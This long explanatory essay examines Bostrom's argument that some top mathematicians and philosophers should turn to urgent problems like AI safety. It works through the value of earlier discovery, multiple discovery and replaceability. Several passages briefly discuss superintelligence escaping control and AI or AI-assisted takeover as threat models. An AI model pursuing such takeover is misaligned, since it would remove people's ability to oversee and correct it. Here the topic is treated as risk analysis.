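# Differential progress: directing researchers toward problems where an earlier solution makes a real difference

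## The argument and where it comes from

Differential progress means changing the order in which advances arrive, so that those that reduce risk come before those that raise it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea for technologies in 2002. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) applied a related idea to how gifted researchers spend their careers. He argued that the value of a discovery lies only in having the answer sooner than it would otherwise have come, so some of the best theoretical researchers should set aside problems that can wait and work on more urgent ones. He considered this shift urgent because artificial intelligence (AI) might overtake people at exactly the kind of work these researchers do well, and he feared that the arrival of such AI could go catastrophically wrong.

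The argument takes up less than two pages and a couple of endnotes, but following it would be hard for people who have spent decades getting good at one thing. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a new Fields medallist, made the kind of move it recommends by leaving pure mathematics for AI safety.

### "Philosophy with a deadline"

The passage opens the book's last chapter and relies on ideas from earlier ones. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. It could appear through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines improving machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Good called the first such machine "the last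 invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of Bostrom's book is about that condition. If it isn't met, he sees an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

A colleague of Bostrom's likes to joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: that he "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom finds this harsh but thinks it hints at a truth, which he explains by redefining a discovery as moving the arrival of a piece of information from a later date to an earlier one. If a mathematician proves a theorem that a rival would have proved a year later, the contribution is one extra year of having the proof, even if the proof is brilliant and the theorem deep.

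Solving a problem a year earlier can be very valuable. Bostrom thinks this is most plausible when people use the answer immediately, either for a practical purpose or as a foundation for more theory. In the theoretical case, he requires that the further work itself be important and urgent. Without this condition, almost any theorem would qualify, since nearly every result in pure mathematics supports some other result. The chain of theorems therefore has to end in something that somebody needs by a certain time.

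He then compares the value of having the solution earlier with what the same person could have achieved by working on something else. He suggests that in some cases a Fields Medal might mark "a life spent solving the wrong problem", such as one chosen mainly because it was famously hard.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about philosophy. Some philosophical questions bear on existential risk and many do not, though he grants that those that do not may be worth answering for their own sake. He writes that the world would be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics, cosmology or string theory. He proposes putting off some of the eternal questions for a little while and leaving them to "our hopefully more competent successors", while present thinkers work to ensure that there are such successors. The argument is partly aimed at people who care only about philosophy. If a superintelligence,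 or even a moderately enhanced human, would answer the great questions far better than anyone now alive, then philosophers who want answers do best by helping that successor arrive safely.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom writes in continuous prose and does not number his claims. Put in order, they run like this:

1. A discovery is worth what it is worth to have the answer earlier.
2. For many problems in pure mathematics and philosophy an earlier answer is worth little. For some problems it is worth a great deal.
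3. More capable successors will probably soon answer the problems that can wait, and answer them better than people can now.
4. Some of the best minds could help with the problems that cannot wait.

Therefore, at the margin, some of these people should move.

The opening claim covers only the value of the information that research produces. Bostrom adds in an endnote that some research is also worthwhile because it entertains, educates, accredits or uplifts the people who do it. Someone who thinks most of the value of mathematics comes from doing it could accept his account of discovery but not the conclusion he draws from it.

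An urgent problem's answer loses much of its value if it comes after a certain event or time, and a deferrable problem's answer is worth almost as much later. The distinction doesn't depend on how deep the problem is. A profound question about the structure of numbers may be able to wait fifty years, while an unglamorous question about how to supervise a machine may not. For Bostrom, the event is the intelligence explosion, and he wants people to work on problems that must be solved before it.

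The forecast about successors matters most to the argument because it implies that little is lost by postponing the deferrable problems, and it also sets the deadline for the urgent ones. Without it, rivals still duplicate each other's theorems and a year gained may still be worth little, but there is no particular reason to hurry toward anything. The book as a whole is less firm about this forecast than the passage is. In his preface Bostrom calls it "somewhat likely" that machine superintelligence will arrive this century, and he says that no part of his argument requires a breakthrough to be close. Eighty years is hard to call "a little while", and someone who took the long end of that range seriously would have to consider what would be lost by leaving eighty years of mathematics undone.

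Many experts in 2014 and 2015 thought even that range was too short. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, included one such expert's view alongside the chapter in *Superintelligence 29*, the group's last discussion. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he did not know how to work on it productively. A remote danger would mean a remote deadline, but if nobody can yet do useful work on the problem, moving talented people to it gains no time even if the deadline is close.

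Ng's second complaint applies to the claim that the best minds could help. Grace asked her readers whether potential Fields medallists should move into AI safety research, which is meant to ensure that AI systems do what is intended and do not cause catastrophe. One reader wondered why she had stopped at potential medallists. Another thought that engineers would be more useful if time really was short. A few forum comments don't settle the question, but the second reader found a real gap in the claim, because even one of the best theoretical minds alive can lack the skill that an urgent problem requires.

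Bostrom recommends working on problems that are elastic, meaning that an extra unit of effort solves them much sooner or much more fully. Encouraging kindness is important and urgent, he says, but a few more people working on it would probably change little. He also wants problems whose solution would do good across a wide range of scenarios. By these criteria, he ranks two things highest. One is strategic analysis, a search for considerations that could overturn present views about what to aim for. The other is building capacity, for example a network of well-informed donors and a research field whose members care about safety. Technical work on making machines safe comes after these, among the "particular measures", with a warning that some of it would also help people build powerful machines faster. A first-rate theorist might be good at strategic analysis, which needs original thinking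 across several disciplines, but a talent for topology seems irrelevant to recruiting donors.

### What the endnote rules out

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, expected the joke about the medal to anger many of his fellow mathematicians, and he asked those it angered to keep reading. This was sensible advice because Bostrom's most important qualification is in an endnote about fifty pages later.

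In that note Bostrom suggests that, at the margin, some of the best minds might want to turn to theoretical problems where it matters whether the answer comes a little sooner, once they realise that machines may soon outdo them. He is not suggesting that nobody should work on pure mathematics or philosophy. He thinks it is probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity without regard to usefulness, and he does not think these subjects are especially wasteful compared with "all the other dissipations of academia or society at large".

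A claim "at the margin", a term from economics, is about the effect of having a few more or a few fewer people work on a problem, given how many already do. Someone can believe that the world needs thousands of pure mathematicians and still think the next very good one would accomplish more in another field. Häggström wrote that of the many thousands of researchers working on AI in 2014, only a tiny fraction showed a serious interest in how to control a superintelligent machine. A handful of newcomers from pure mathematics would have made that group noticeably larger while barely reducing the number of pure mathematicians.

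Bostrom asks whether it was important to have the medallists' theorems sooner. He does not dispute the importance of the theorems themselves, and he does not want to close mathematics departments.

Häggström's post drew other misreadings in the comments. One commenter took the proposal as a version of the old idea that free researchers would benefit from a little more direction, this time with a very small group, possibly Bostrom himself, choosing the topics. Häggström answered that having opinions about which research is pressing is different from wanting to command the world's researchers. He said that he prefers one dance orchestra to another but has no wish to stop people from listening to the other. The text supports him, since Bostrom says only that some people "might" want to shift their attention. The same commenter also supposed that Bostrom was recommending AI research in general.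 Bostrom's position is nearly the opposite, as he warns that solving some technical problems in AI may do harm if it speeds up the development of the machines without doing as much for the methods of controlling them.

The endnote limits how many people the argument applies to, but it doesn't change the comparison for those people. A great mathematician who stays in mathematics may still be giving up a more valuable use of her years. Bostrom also never says how many "some" is, so the claim is easy to accept in general but hard to act on, because a particular mathematician cannot tell from it whether she is one of the people who should leave.

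### The older idea of differential development

Bostrom had been thinking about these questions for a long time. The book's bibliography lists his unpublished 1997 manuscript, subtitled "How Philosophers Could Make Themselves Useful". His 2002 paper on existential risks introduced differential technological development, which he restates in the chapter before the passage about the medal. The principle is to hold back dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against nature or other technologies. People often object that holding back a technology is futile because someone will develop it anyway. Bostrom points out that researchers almost never use this reasoning to turn down more funding. He also shows that one can accept most of the objection. Even if continued research will eventually produce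 every important capability, the order in which they arrive can matter. He compares research effort to sand poured into a box. The box eventually fills, but where you pour determines where the sand piles up first. Other things equal, he would rather have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, since superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not reduce the dangers of superintelligence. An imaginary device that sped up literally everything by the same factor would make no difference.

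In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", meaning that society should advance its wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risks faster than its technological power. Brian Tomasik developed the idea further in 2013. Muehlhauser and Salamon's call for faster philosophical progress appears to conflict with Bostrom's 2014 advice to postpone some philosophy. The two are consistent only if society speeds up the parts of philosophy that help people understand and handle the coming risks, and leaves the rest of metaphysics for later.

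All these proposals, like the argument about the Fields Medal, rest on the assumption that the answer or the machine will probably come anyway, and that any influence people still have is over when it comes. But the proposals are about which advances come first, while the medal argument is about what a gifted individual should work on. A number theorist who proves a famous conjecture ten years early has built nothing dangerous and delayed nothing protective, so a defender of differential technological development has no complaint against her. The question Bostrom raised in 2014 still applies to her, which is what those ten years were worth to anybody and what else she could have done with the time it took to gain them.

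## What it is worth to have an answer sooner

Bostrom opens with the claim that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer earlier. This applies both to answers that yield a benefit every year from the day people have them and to answers that help only if people have them before something happens, but the value is calculated differently in each case.

### Two formulas

Suppose an answer yields a steady benefit b each year, and a researcher moves its arrival forward by d years. People then enjoy d more years of the benefit, so the work is worth

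b × d.

In this formula, d is the time gained, or how much earlier an answer arrives because a particular researcher or team worked on it. For example, a theorem might lead to a better way of scheduling freight trains and save railways $20 million a year. If a mathematician proves it three months before a rival would have, she contributes $5 million. Over fifty years the theorem saves $1 billion, but 99.5% of that would have been saved without her. If the rival had been ten years behind, she would have contributed $200 million.

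Either factor can make the product small. Bostrom stresses problems that somebody else would soon have solved, where d is small. But if nobody uses a theorem, b is close to zero, and even getting it a century sooner is worth little by this measure. A critic of the medallist therefore doesn't have to show that rivals were close behind her.

The formula still holds when adoption is slow. If railways take fifteen years to switch to the new method, an earlier proof makes the whole switch happen earlier. The total gain is still the full yearly benefit times d, and the railways collect it during the years of adoption. After that, they are no better off for having had the proof early. The formula fails if an earlier discovery also means that the method is replaced earlier. If a better method always replaces this one thirty years after this one is discovered, the railways get thirty years of use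 whenever the discovery comes, and an earlier discovery only makes those years start sooner.

For an answer that people need before a certain event, the work is worth

Δp × S,

where Δp is the rise in the probability of having the answer in time and S is what is at stake. Suppose a dam's collapse would cost $4 billion and a method for predicting the collapse would let engineers prevent it. A team that raises the chance of having the method in time from 30% to 35% has done work worth $200 million, as much as the railway theorem with its ten years gained.

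The rise in probability depends on when the event might happen. If the dam will collapse at some point in the next twenty years, with each year equally likely, then moving the method from year twelve to year ten raises the chance of having it in time by two twentieths, or ten percentage points, which is worth $400 million. If the engineers know that the dam will collapse in year fifteen, getting the method two years sooner is valuable only if it then arrives before the collapse. Moving it from year sixteen to year fourteen is worth the whole $4 billion. Moving it from year twelve to year ten is worth nothing because it arrives in time either way, and the same is true of moving it from year eighteen to year sixteen because it is too late either way.

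Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper about the effects of faster computing, gives four reasons why it can be valuable for something to happen faster or earlier. More of it can happen in a given period, as when a factory speeds up. People have more time for other things. A result can arrive in time to be useful, unlike a weather forecast that takes years to calculate. And the order of events can change, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease before rather than after it becomes life-threatening.

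Of the reasons for wanting an answer sooner, the one about order matters most for Bostrom's argument because it creates deadlines. Sandberg first calls time a non-renewable resource, then corrects this to position in time, since it often matters that X comes before Y. Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them, which became possible only when detection, transmission and reaction were together fast enough. Airbag electronics must decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. Engineers could already manage that in the early 1970s, and faster electronics have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated, which is a different and smaller benefit than meeting the deadline.

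The order of discoveries can also make an early answer harmful. Sandberg's examples include inventing an offensive technology before any defence against it exists. In such cases b or S is negative in the formulas, and a researcher who brings the answer forward by five years adds five years of harm.

He also points out that if computers keep getting faster, delaying a long calculation to run it on a better machine can get the answer sooner. Suppose a calculation would take six years on today's computers, computers double in speed every two years, and nobody can change machines halfway through. Someone who starts now finishes in six years, while someone who waits two years needs only three more and finishes in five. The argument for leaving some problems to more capable successors is similar, except that no one can predict the successors' progress as precisely.

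### Speeding progress up and changing where it leads

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what earlier progress is worth over the whole future. He plots how well things are going for humanity at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He defines an advancement as a shift of the entire curve to the left, so everything that would have happened from now on happens a little earlier.

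If humanity's future ends on a fixed date, an advancement of d years removes d years at the present level and adds d years at the final level. Its value is roughly

(final level − present level) × d.

Suppose life now is worth 1 unit a year and life at the end is worth 10. Moving all progress forward by one year then adds 9 units. This gain depends only on the difference between the two values, so it is the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion.

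The result changes if faster progress also brings the end forward. The year at the present level still disappears, but no extra year at the end replaces it, so the advancement causes a loss of 1 unit. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. An end caused by the sun burning out would come on a fixed date, while an end caused by a weapon that people eventually invent would come sooner if they invented it sooner. The essay takes no position on which is more likely. It objects that historians can show in great detail that progress has improved people's lives without addressing whether faster progress brings the end forward.

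Ord then compares advancements with work that lowers existential risk. Suppose someone raises the chance of surviving the dangers of the near future from 80% to 81%. The expected value of everything afterwards rises by 1.25%. If humanity would last a million years after surviving those dangers, at an average of about 10 units a year, the increase is worth roughly 100,000 units in expectation, compared with 9 for the one-year advancement. Ord also thinks that moving all progress forward by a year might take something like a year's work by everyone alive, so any one person's advancement would be far smaller.

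*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a much earlier paper, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. Bostrom estimated how many people could live in our supercluster of galaxies if a technologically advanced civilisation settled it. On his figures, each second of delay loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives in computer simulations, or more than 10 trillion biological ones. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concluded that, for a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million.

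These sums depend on ethical assumptions. Bostrom and Ord both add up value across all future people, giving later people equal weight. Bostrom points out that someone who cares mainly about people now alive would have to weigh speed against safety, because those people may die of old age before the benefits come. Ord's method also leaves out duties and rights. The ranking is more reliable than the exact ratio, because a shorter future or a lower average would have to shrink the 100,000 units enormously before a year's general progress came out ahead.

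Ord's distinction matches the two formulas fairly closely. The formula b × d applies to a typical discovery, which improves things from the time people have it. Somebody else would usually have made the discovery later, so Ord does not count it as a permanent gain. To have a permanent effect, an action must change something that later people could not have put right, for instance by preventing a catastrophe or by improving humanity's values shortly before they become fixed. Δp × S applies to these actions, and S can be as large as the rest of the future. Bostrom's claim is therefore compatible with some discoveries doing more than shifting benefits in time, because having an answer earlier can decide whether a catastrophe happens.

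### Two proofs on the same day

In a footnote to *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Häggström, who otherwise endorses Bostrom's account of discovery, describes a case in which it gives a strange result. The case concerns a conjecture that the physicist Giorgio Parisi made in 1998. A manager has n jobs and n machines and must give each machine one job. The cost of running a job on a machine is random, with an average of 1, and follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Parisi conjectured that the cheapest possible arrangement would cost, on average,

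1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

With two jobs that makes 1.25. As the number of jobs grows, the sum approaches π²/6, about 1.645.

According to Häggström, two groups of mathematicians announced proofs on the same day. One group was his friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund. The other published its proof in *Proofs of the Parisi and Coppersmith-Sorkin Random Assignment Conjectures* (Nair, Prabhakar and Sharma, 2005), which notes that Linusson and Wästlund had announced theirs simultaneously and independently, using quite a different approach.

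Häggström makes three assumptions for the sake of argument: the two efforts were independent, a second proof adds no value to the first, and without either group the proof would have taken another ten years. He calls the first almost true, the second plainly false and the third pure speculation. Under these assumptions, the proof would have arrived on the same day if Linusson and Wästlund had never worked on the problem, so their work saved no time. The same is true of the other group. But if neither group had worked on it, the proof would have come ten years later, so the two groups together saved ten years even though each group's contribution, counted separately, is zero.

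Things are often worth more together than apart. Häggström's example is a hot dog and a bun, each of which he might not want without the other. The two papers differ from this example because each contained the entire proof, while neither a hot dog nor a bun is a meal by itself.

Saying that each paper had some value of its own wouldn't solve the puzzle, because it wouldn't explain what happened to the ten years. Two proofs can illuminate a result from different sides, but the history gives less support than one might expect to the idea that the second proof added something here. *A proof of a conjecture of Buck, Chan and Robbins*, by Linusson and Wästlund, proves a more general result and gives a proof of Parisi's formula that the pair described as shorter, simpler and more insightful than their first. They got there by combining their own method with earlier work by Marshall Buck, Clara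 Chan and David Robbins, without using the rival proof.

A better reply is to judge each group by its expected gain before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose each group independently had a 50% chance of success. One group alone would have a 50% chance of gaining ten years, or five years on average. With two groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, so the average gain is 7.5 years. Adding a second group is therefore worth 2.5 years, and a third would add 1.25 more.

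How much the second group added depends on how far its chances of success overlapped with the first group's. It would add nothing if both relied on the same idea and would succeed or fail together, and five years if its method worked exactly when the first one failed. The two groups took quite different approaches, so the overlap may have been modest, but nobody can recover the real probabilities.

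This reply helps a researcher or funder decide whether a particular group should work on a problem, given what others are doing. When a famous problem draws many groups, each additional group brings the solution forward by less. Suppose every group has the same constant chance of succeeding in any given year, and one group working alone would take ten years on average. Two groups would cut the average wait for the first success to five years. Ten would cut it to one year, and an eleventh would save only another 33 days.

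Another reply is to divide the credit with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each group's credit is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the groups could arrive. If Linusson and Wästlund arrive first, they add ten years and the other group adds nothing. In the reverse order, the other group adds the ten years. Each group therefore gets five years of credit, and the shares add up to the ten years that the two groups gained together. The method also works for the hot dog and the bun. Removing either one destroys the meal, so crediting each with what it adds given the other would count the meal twice. Shapley's method gives each half the credit.

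A group's share of the credit is a sensible basis for a prize, but it can be a poor guide to what to work on. In the example of two groups with a 50% chance each, Shapley's method, applied to expected gains, gives each group the average of 5 and 2.5, or 3.75 years. Suppose either group could move to a neglected problem of equal value and expect to gain three years there. A group that went by its share of the credit would stay, because three is less than 3.75, and the expected total would be 7.5 years. If it moved, it would expect to gain three years on the new problem and its rival would still expect to gain five on Parisi's problem, making eight. The group should compare the three years it would gain by moving with the 2.5 it adds by staying.

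Even that comparison can mislead if both groups make it at once, because each may assume the other will carry on, and both may leave. If each then found its own neglected problem worth three years, they would gain six years in total, less than if both had stayed. Anyone who wants to use Bostrom's claim therefore needs some idea of who else is acting on it. Few people are currently leaving mathematics for this reason, so there is little danger of everyone leaving at once.

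The puzzle shows that time gained is a poor measure of what somebody deserves, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's claim as a guide to decisions made in advance. The joke about the Fields Medal confuses the two because it sounds like a judgment of the winner's achievement, when the argument behind it is about how she should spend her time.

### How much time individuals gain

Once someone has made a discovery, nobody can observe when a rival would have made it. The best evidence comes from multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same result at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 examples from histories of science and technology. Familiar cases include calculus, developed by both Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, proposed by both Darwin and Wallace. Ogburn and Thomas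 argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, a discovery becomes almost inevitable.

Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries fills several pages, but it doesn't show how common they are among discoveries in general, because the two collected only multiples and didn't count the discoveries that one person made alone. The entries also depend on what a historian counts as the same discovery. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of the calculus, for example, differed in notation and foundations. Even discoveries made at "about the same time" can be far enough apart for the earlier date to matter. John Napier published his logarithms in 1614 and Joost Bürgi published his in 1620, and having them six years sooner would have helped an astronomer doing long multiplications by hand.

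The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples in detail, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. Merton proposed that multiples are the norm, and that most apparent singletons, discoveries with only one known author, would have been multiples if publication had not stopped other researchers. A scientist who reads that someone else has solved her problem usually drops it, and historians never learn that she was working on it. Merton cited the physicist Lord Kelvin, whose papers record at least 32 times when he learned that others had also made his discoveries.

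This is a good reason to think that lists of multiples are too short. But Merton's proposal is hard to test, because a lone discovery can always count as a race that ended early. Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce figures similar to Merton's. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, about 184 apples would have two people reaching for them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four. These numbers are close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But 368 apples would have only one person reaching for them, which is 58% of all the apples picked, and another 368 would have none. Merton's data are therefore compatible with a world in which most discoveries are made by one person and many possible discoveries are not made at all.

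Price's model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how much longer someone else would have taken to make the single discoveries. It also treats all problems as equally attractive, whereas researchers crowd around some and ignore others. A problem's fame is evidence both that an earlier solution would gain little time and that it would gain a lot. Many people are probably working on a famous conjecture, so another solution might soon have followed. But if the conjecture has defeated many able people for decades, whoever would have solved it next may have been far from a solution.

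Hindsight makes such judgments harder still. In a discussion of *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the solution to a philosophical problem tends to seem extremely obvious a generation or two after somebody finds it. If so, people looking back at old discoveries will tend to think someone else would soon have made them.

When a scientist dies, researchers can observe how the field develops without them instead of having to imagine it in hindsight. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more,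 and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these newcomers came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work.

The result suggests that fields recover from the loss of a leading figure and that some stars, while alive, discourage others from entering. It doesn't show whether the newcomers made the discoveries that the dead scientist would have made, or when. Papers and citations are also a rough measure of answers. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010), an earlier study of fewer deaths, found a more lasting loss among the star's co-authors, who published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, for years afterwards. The star had given them something that was hard to replace, even though the field carried on.

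In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between research teams directly, using the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. Scientists often deposit a structure before publishing it, and the bank keeps it confidential in the meantime. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had independently completed the same structure before either team's work became public. The teams that came second were only 2.5% less likely to publish, and their papers received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners'.

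The winners of these races made the result available only slightly sooner, since their rivals had already finished the work. The citations also suggest that the second result was worth something to other scientists, though some may have cited both papers out of fairness. Häggström had assumed, for simplicity, that it was worth nothing. The method misses teams that gave up before depositing anything, so it cannot measure how often being scooped ends a project. It also covers a field where everyone can see what the next target is, whereas a mathematician inventing a new theory has no list of targets and may have no rivals.

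Racing can reduce the benefit of an answer as well as the time gained. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that biologists completed the most promising protein structures faster but to a lower standard, as one would expect if they feared that rivals would finish first. If a race brings an answer forward by a few months but makes it less accurate, b × d overstates what the race achieved unless b is reduced.

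Ord notes that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, which suggests that some group would have invented it in any case. But the phonetic alphabet appeared only once, and historians still dispute whether there would have been an industrial revolution if the first had not begun as it did. People who doubt that discoveries are inevitable point to cases in which somebody seems to have been far ahead of everyone else. A common candidate is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. David Hilbert was working on the equations in the same weeks, but he had learned of the problem from Einstein's lectures that summer, so their near tie is weak evidence of how long the theory would have taken without Einstein.

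An earlier answer gains time for a field only if other people take it up. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists took almost no notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results. Mendel was 34 years ahead, but very few people used his answer in those years, so biology gained almost no time from it.

The evidence as a whole supports a modest version of Bostrom's claim. When many able people are working on a recognised problem, one person's work probably brings the solution forward by months or a few years. For discoveries that open up a subject, the gain might be decades, but there are few examples, and estimates of when someone else would have made the discovery are guesswork. None of these studies gives a typical figure for Fields medallists.

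### The person who would have done it instead

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work if you had not. It applies to jobs as well as discoveries. If a researcher who takes a post is only slightly better than the runner-up, her employer gains only that slight difference by hiring her. The overall effect of her taking the post also depends on what the runner-up does instead.

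Suppose a research group has one post for work on an urgent problem. Ana, who is now a number theorist, would move the answer forward by twelve months, and Ben, the next candidate, by nine. Looking only at the post, Ana adds three months. If she takes it, though, Ben goes to another group and moves an equally important answer forward by four months. If Ben gets the post, Ana stays in number theory, where her work is worth the equivalent of one month. The two outcomes are then

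- Ana in the post and Ben elsewhere: 12 + 4 = 16 months
- Ben in the post and Ana in number theory: 9 + 1 = 10 months.

Ana's move gains six months, twice what the comparison of candidates suggested. Suppose instead that Ben, on losing the post, joins a project that does harm equal to losing four months. Ana's move then yields 12 − 4 = 8 months, against 10 if she stays, so staying does more good. Even if she knows her own abilities well, she may get the answer wrong, because it also depends on what Ben would do without the post.

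After 1992, many Soviet mathematicians emigrated and took jobs in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how their arrival affected the mathematicians already there in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They compared Americans whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' strengths to Americans in fields where Soviet mathematicians had done little. The Americans who faced more competition published less, and the weaker ones often moved to lower-ranked institutions. The newcomers' own papers roughly filled the gap, and Borjas and Doran found no sign that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

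A limited number of posts probably explains much of this, and it affects both the loss and the gain from Bostrom's proposal. When a great mathematician leaves her department, another mathematician will probably take her job, so pure mathematics loses less than her whole output. A crowded field with few posts would also gain less than her whole output when she arrived. She would add most where there was money for another researcher but nobody suitable to hire, because she would then displace no one.

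## Which theoretical problems have a deadline

Bostrom claims that an earlier answer is worth little for many problems in mathematics and philosophy, but a great deal for a few. A researcher who agrees with him still has to work out, before anyone knows the answers, which problems are urgent.

### What to look for in a problem

Bostrom wants people to choose work that is important, urgent, elastic and robustly positive. In her summary, *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace explains "robustly positive" as doing good in many scenarios and on many moral views. People dispute how much weight this criterion deserves.

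A problem that does very well on one criterion can still be a bad choice. In the formula Δp × S, importance is the size of S, while elasticity and urgency together determine Δp, the amount by which one more researcher can raise the probability of having the answer in time. Suppose a problem has a stake of 1,000 units and a researcher would raise that probability by 0.01 percentage points. Her work is worth 0.1 units. If she could raise the probability by 5 percentage points on a problem with a stake of only 10 units, her work there would be worth 0.5 units, five times as much.

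Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, made a similar point more bluntly. He wanted scientists to ask themselves what the important problems in their fields were, but he didn't count a problem as important unless someone had "a reasonable attack" on it. In a passage that *The Hamming Question* quotes, he rules out time travel, teleportation and antigravity for this reason, even though solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there.

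Hamming calls a problem important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, while Bostrom keeps importance and elasticity separate. The difference hardly matters when choosing tomorrow's work, since both would steer a physicist away from antigravity. Bostrom's usage is safer over a longer period, because a problem with a huge stake and no known attack is worth checking on every few years in case somebody finds one, and Hamming's definition would not count it as important.

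### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to AI. They expect that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the years since 1925 running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People in such a period would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, on issues such as new weapons, the ownership of space and the rights of digital beings.

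A sceptic could reply that alignment, or making AI pursue what people want it to, is the only one of these problems that needs attention now. If alignment fails, AI takes over and the other problems no longer matter. If it succeeds, people can ask the aligned superintelligence to solve the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reply for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand helps patients only during the years before that AI arrives. In the formula b × d, d can't be longer than the time until better researchers arrive. If AI will find a drug in six years, a chemist can make it available at most six years earlier, even if finding it without AI would have taken thirty years.

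Other problems arise before AI is good enough to deal with them. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country. If they also controlled the superintelligence that came later, nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

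Other challenges arise late, but the chance to address them ends early, partly because early rules set precedents. Governments are now settling laws and norms on autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one had lasted almost sixty years with little change.

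Time lags can also make a deadline earlier. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not shorten the negotiations much. Officials have to learn about AI at human speed. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office long before.

Finally, people can make some agreements only behind a veil of ignorance, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything. Its expected share is 20%, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to prefer a guaranteed 20% to the gamble. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising, before the race ends, to share the benefits. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to make that promise.

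Nearly all of these deadlines are for laws, treaties and appointments, and being a great mathematician doesn't make someone better at producing them. Theory matters here when somebody has to decide what to put in a law or what goal to give a machine. A theoretical problem gets its deadline from a decision that depends on the answer. A researcher can test a problem by naming the decision, estimating when people will make it, and asking whether a different answer would change it. If nobody can name such a decision, the problem can probably wait.

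There is also useful work to do on problems that can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could get AI's help sooner by collecting good data or by turning vague problems into well-scoped questions. A theorist could spend a month stating a problem precisely and leave the years of work needed to solve it to her successors.

### Starting now or later

A problem can have a deadline and still not need work today. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less clearly people can see what it will look like and how to deal with it, so the same amount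 of work usually achieves more when the threat is close.

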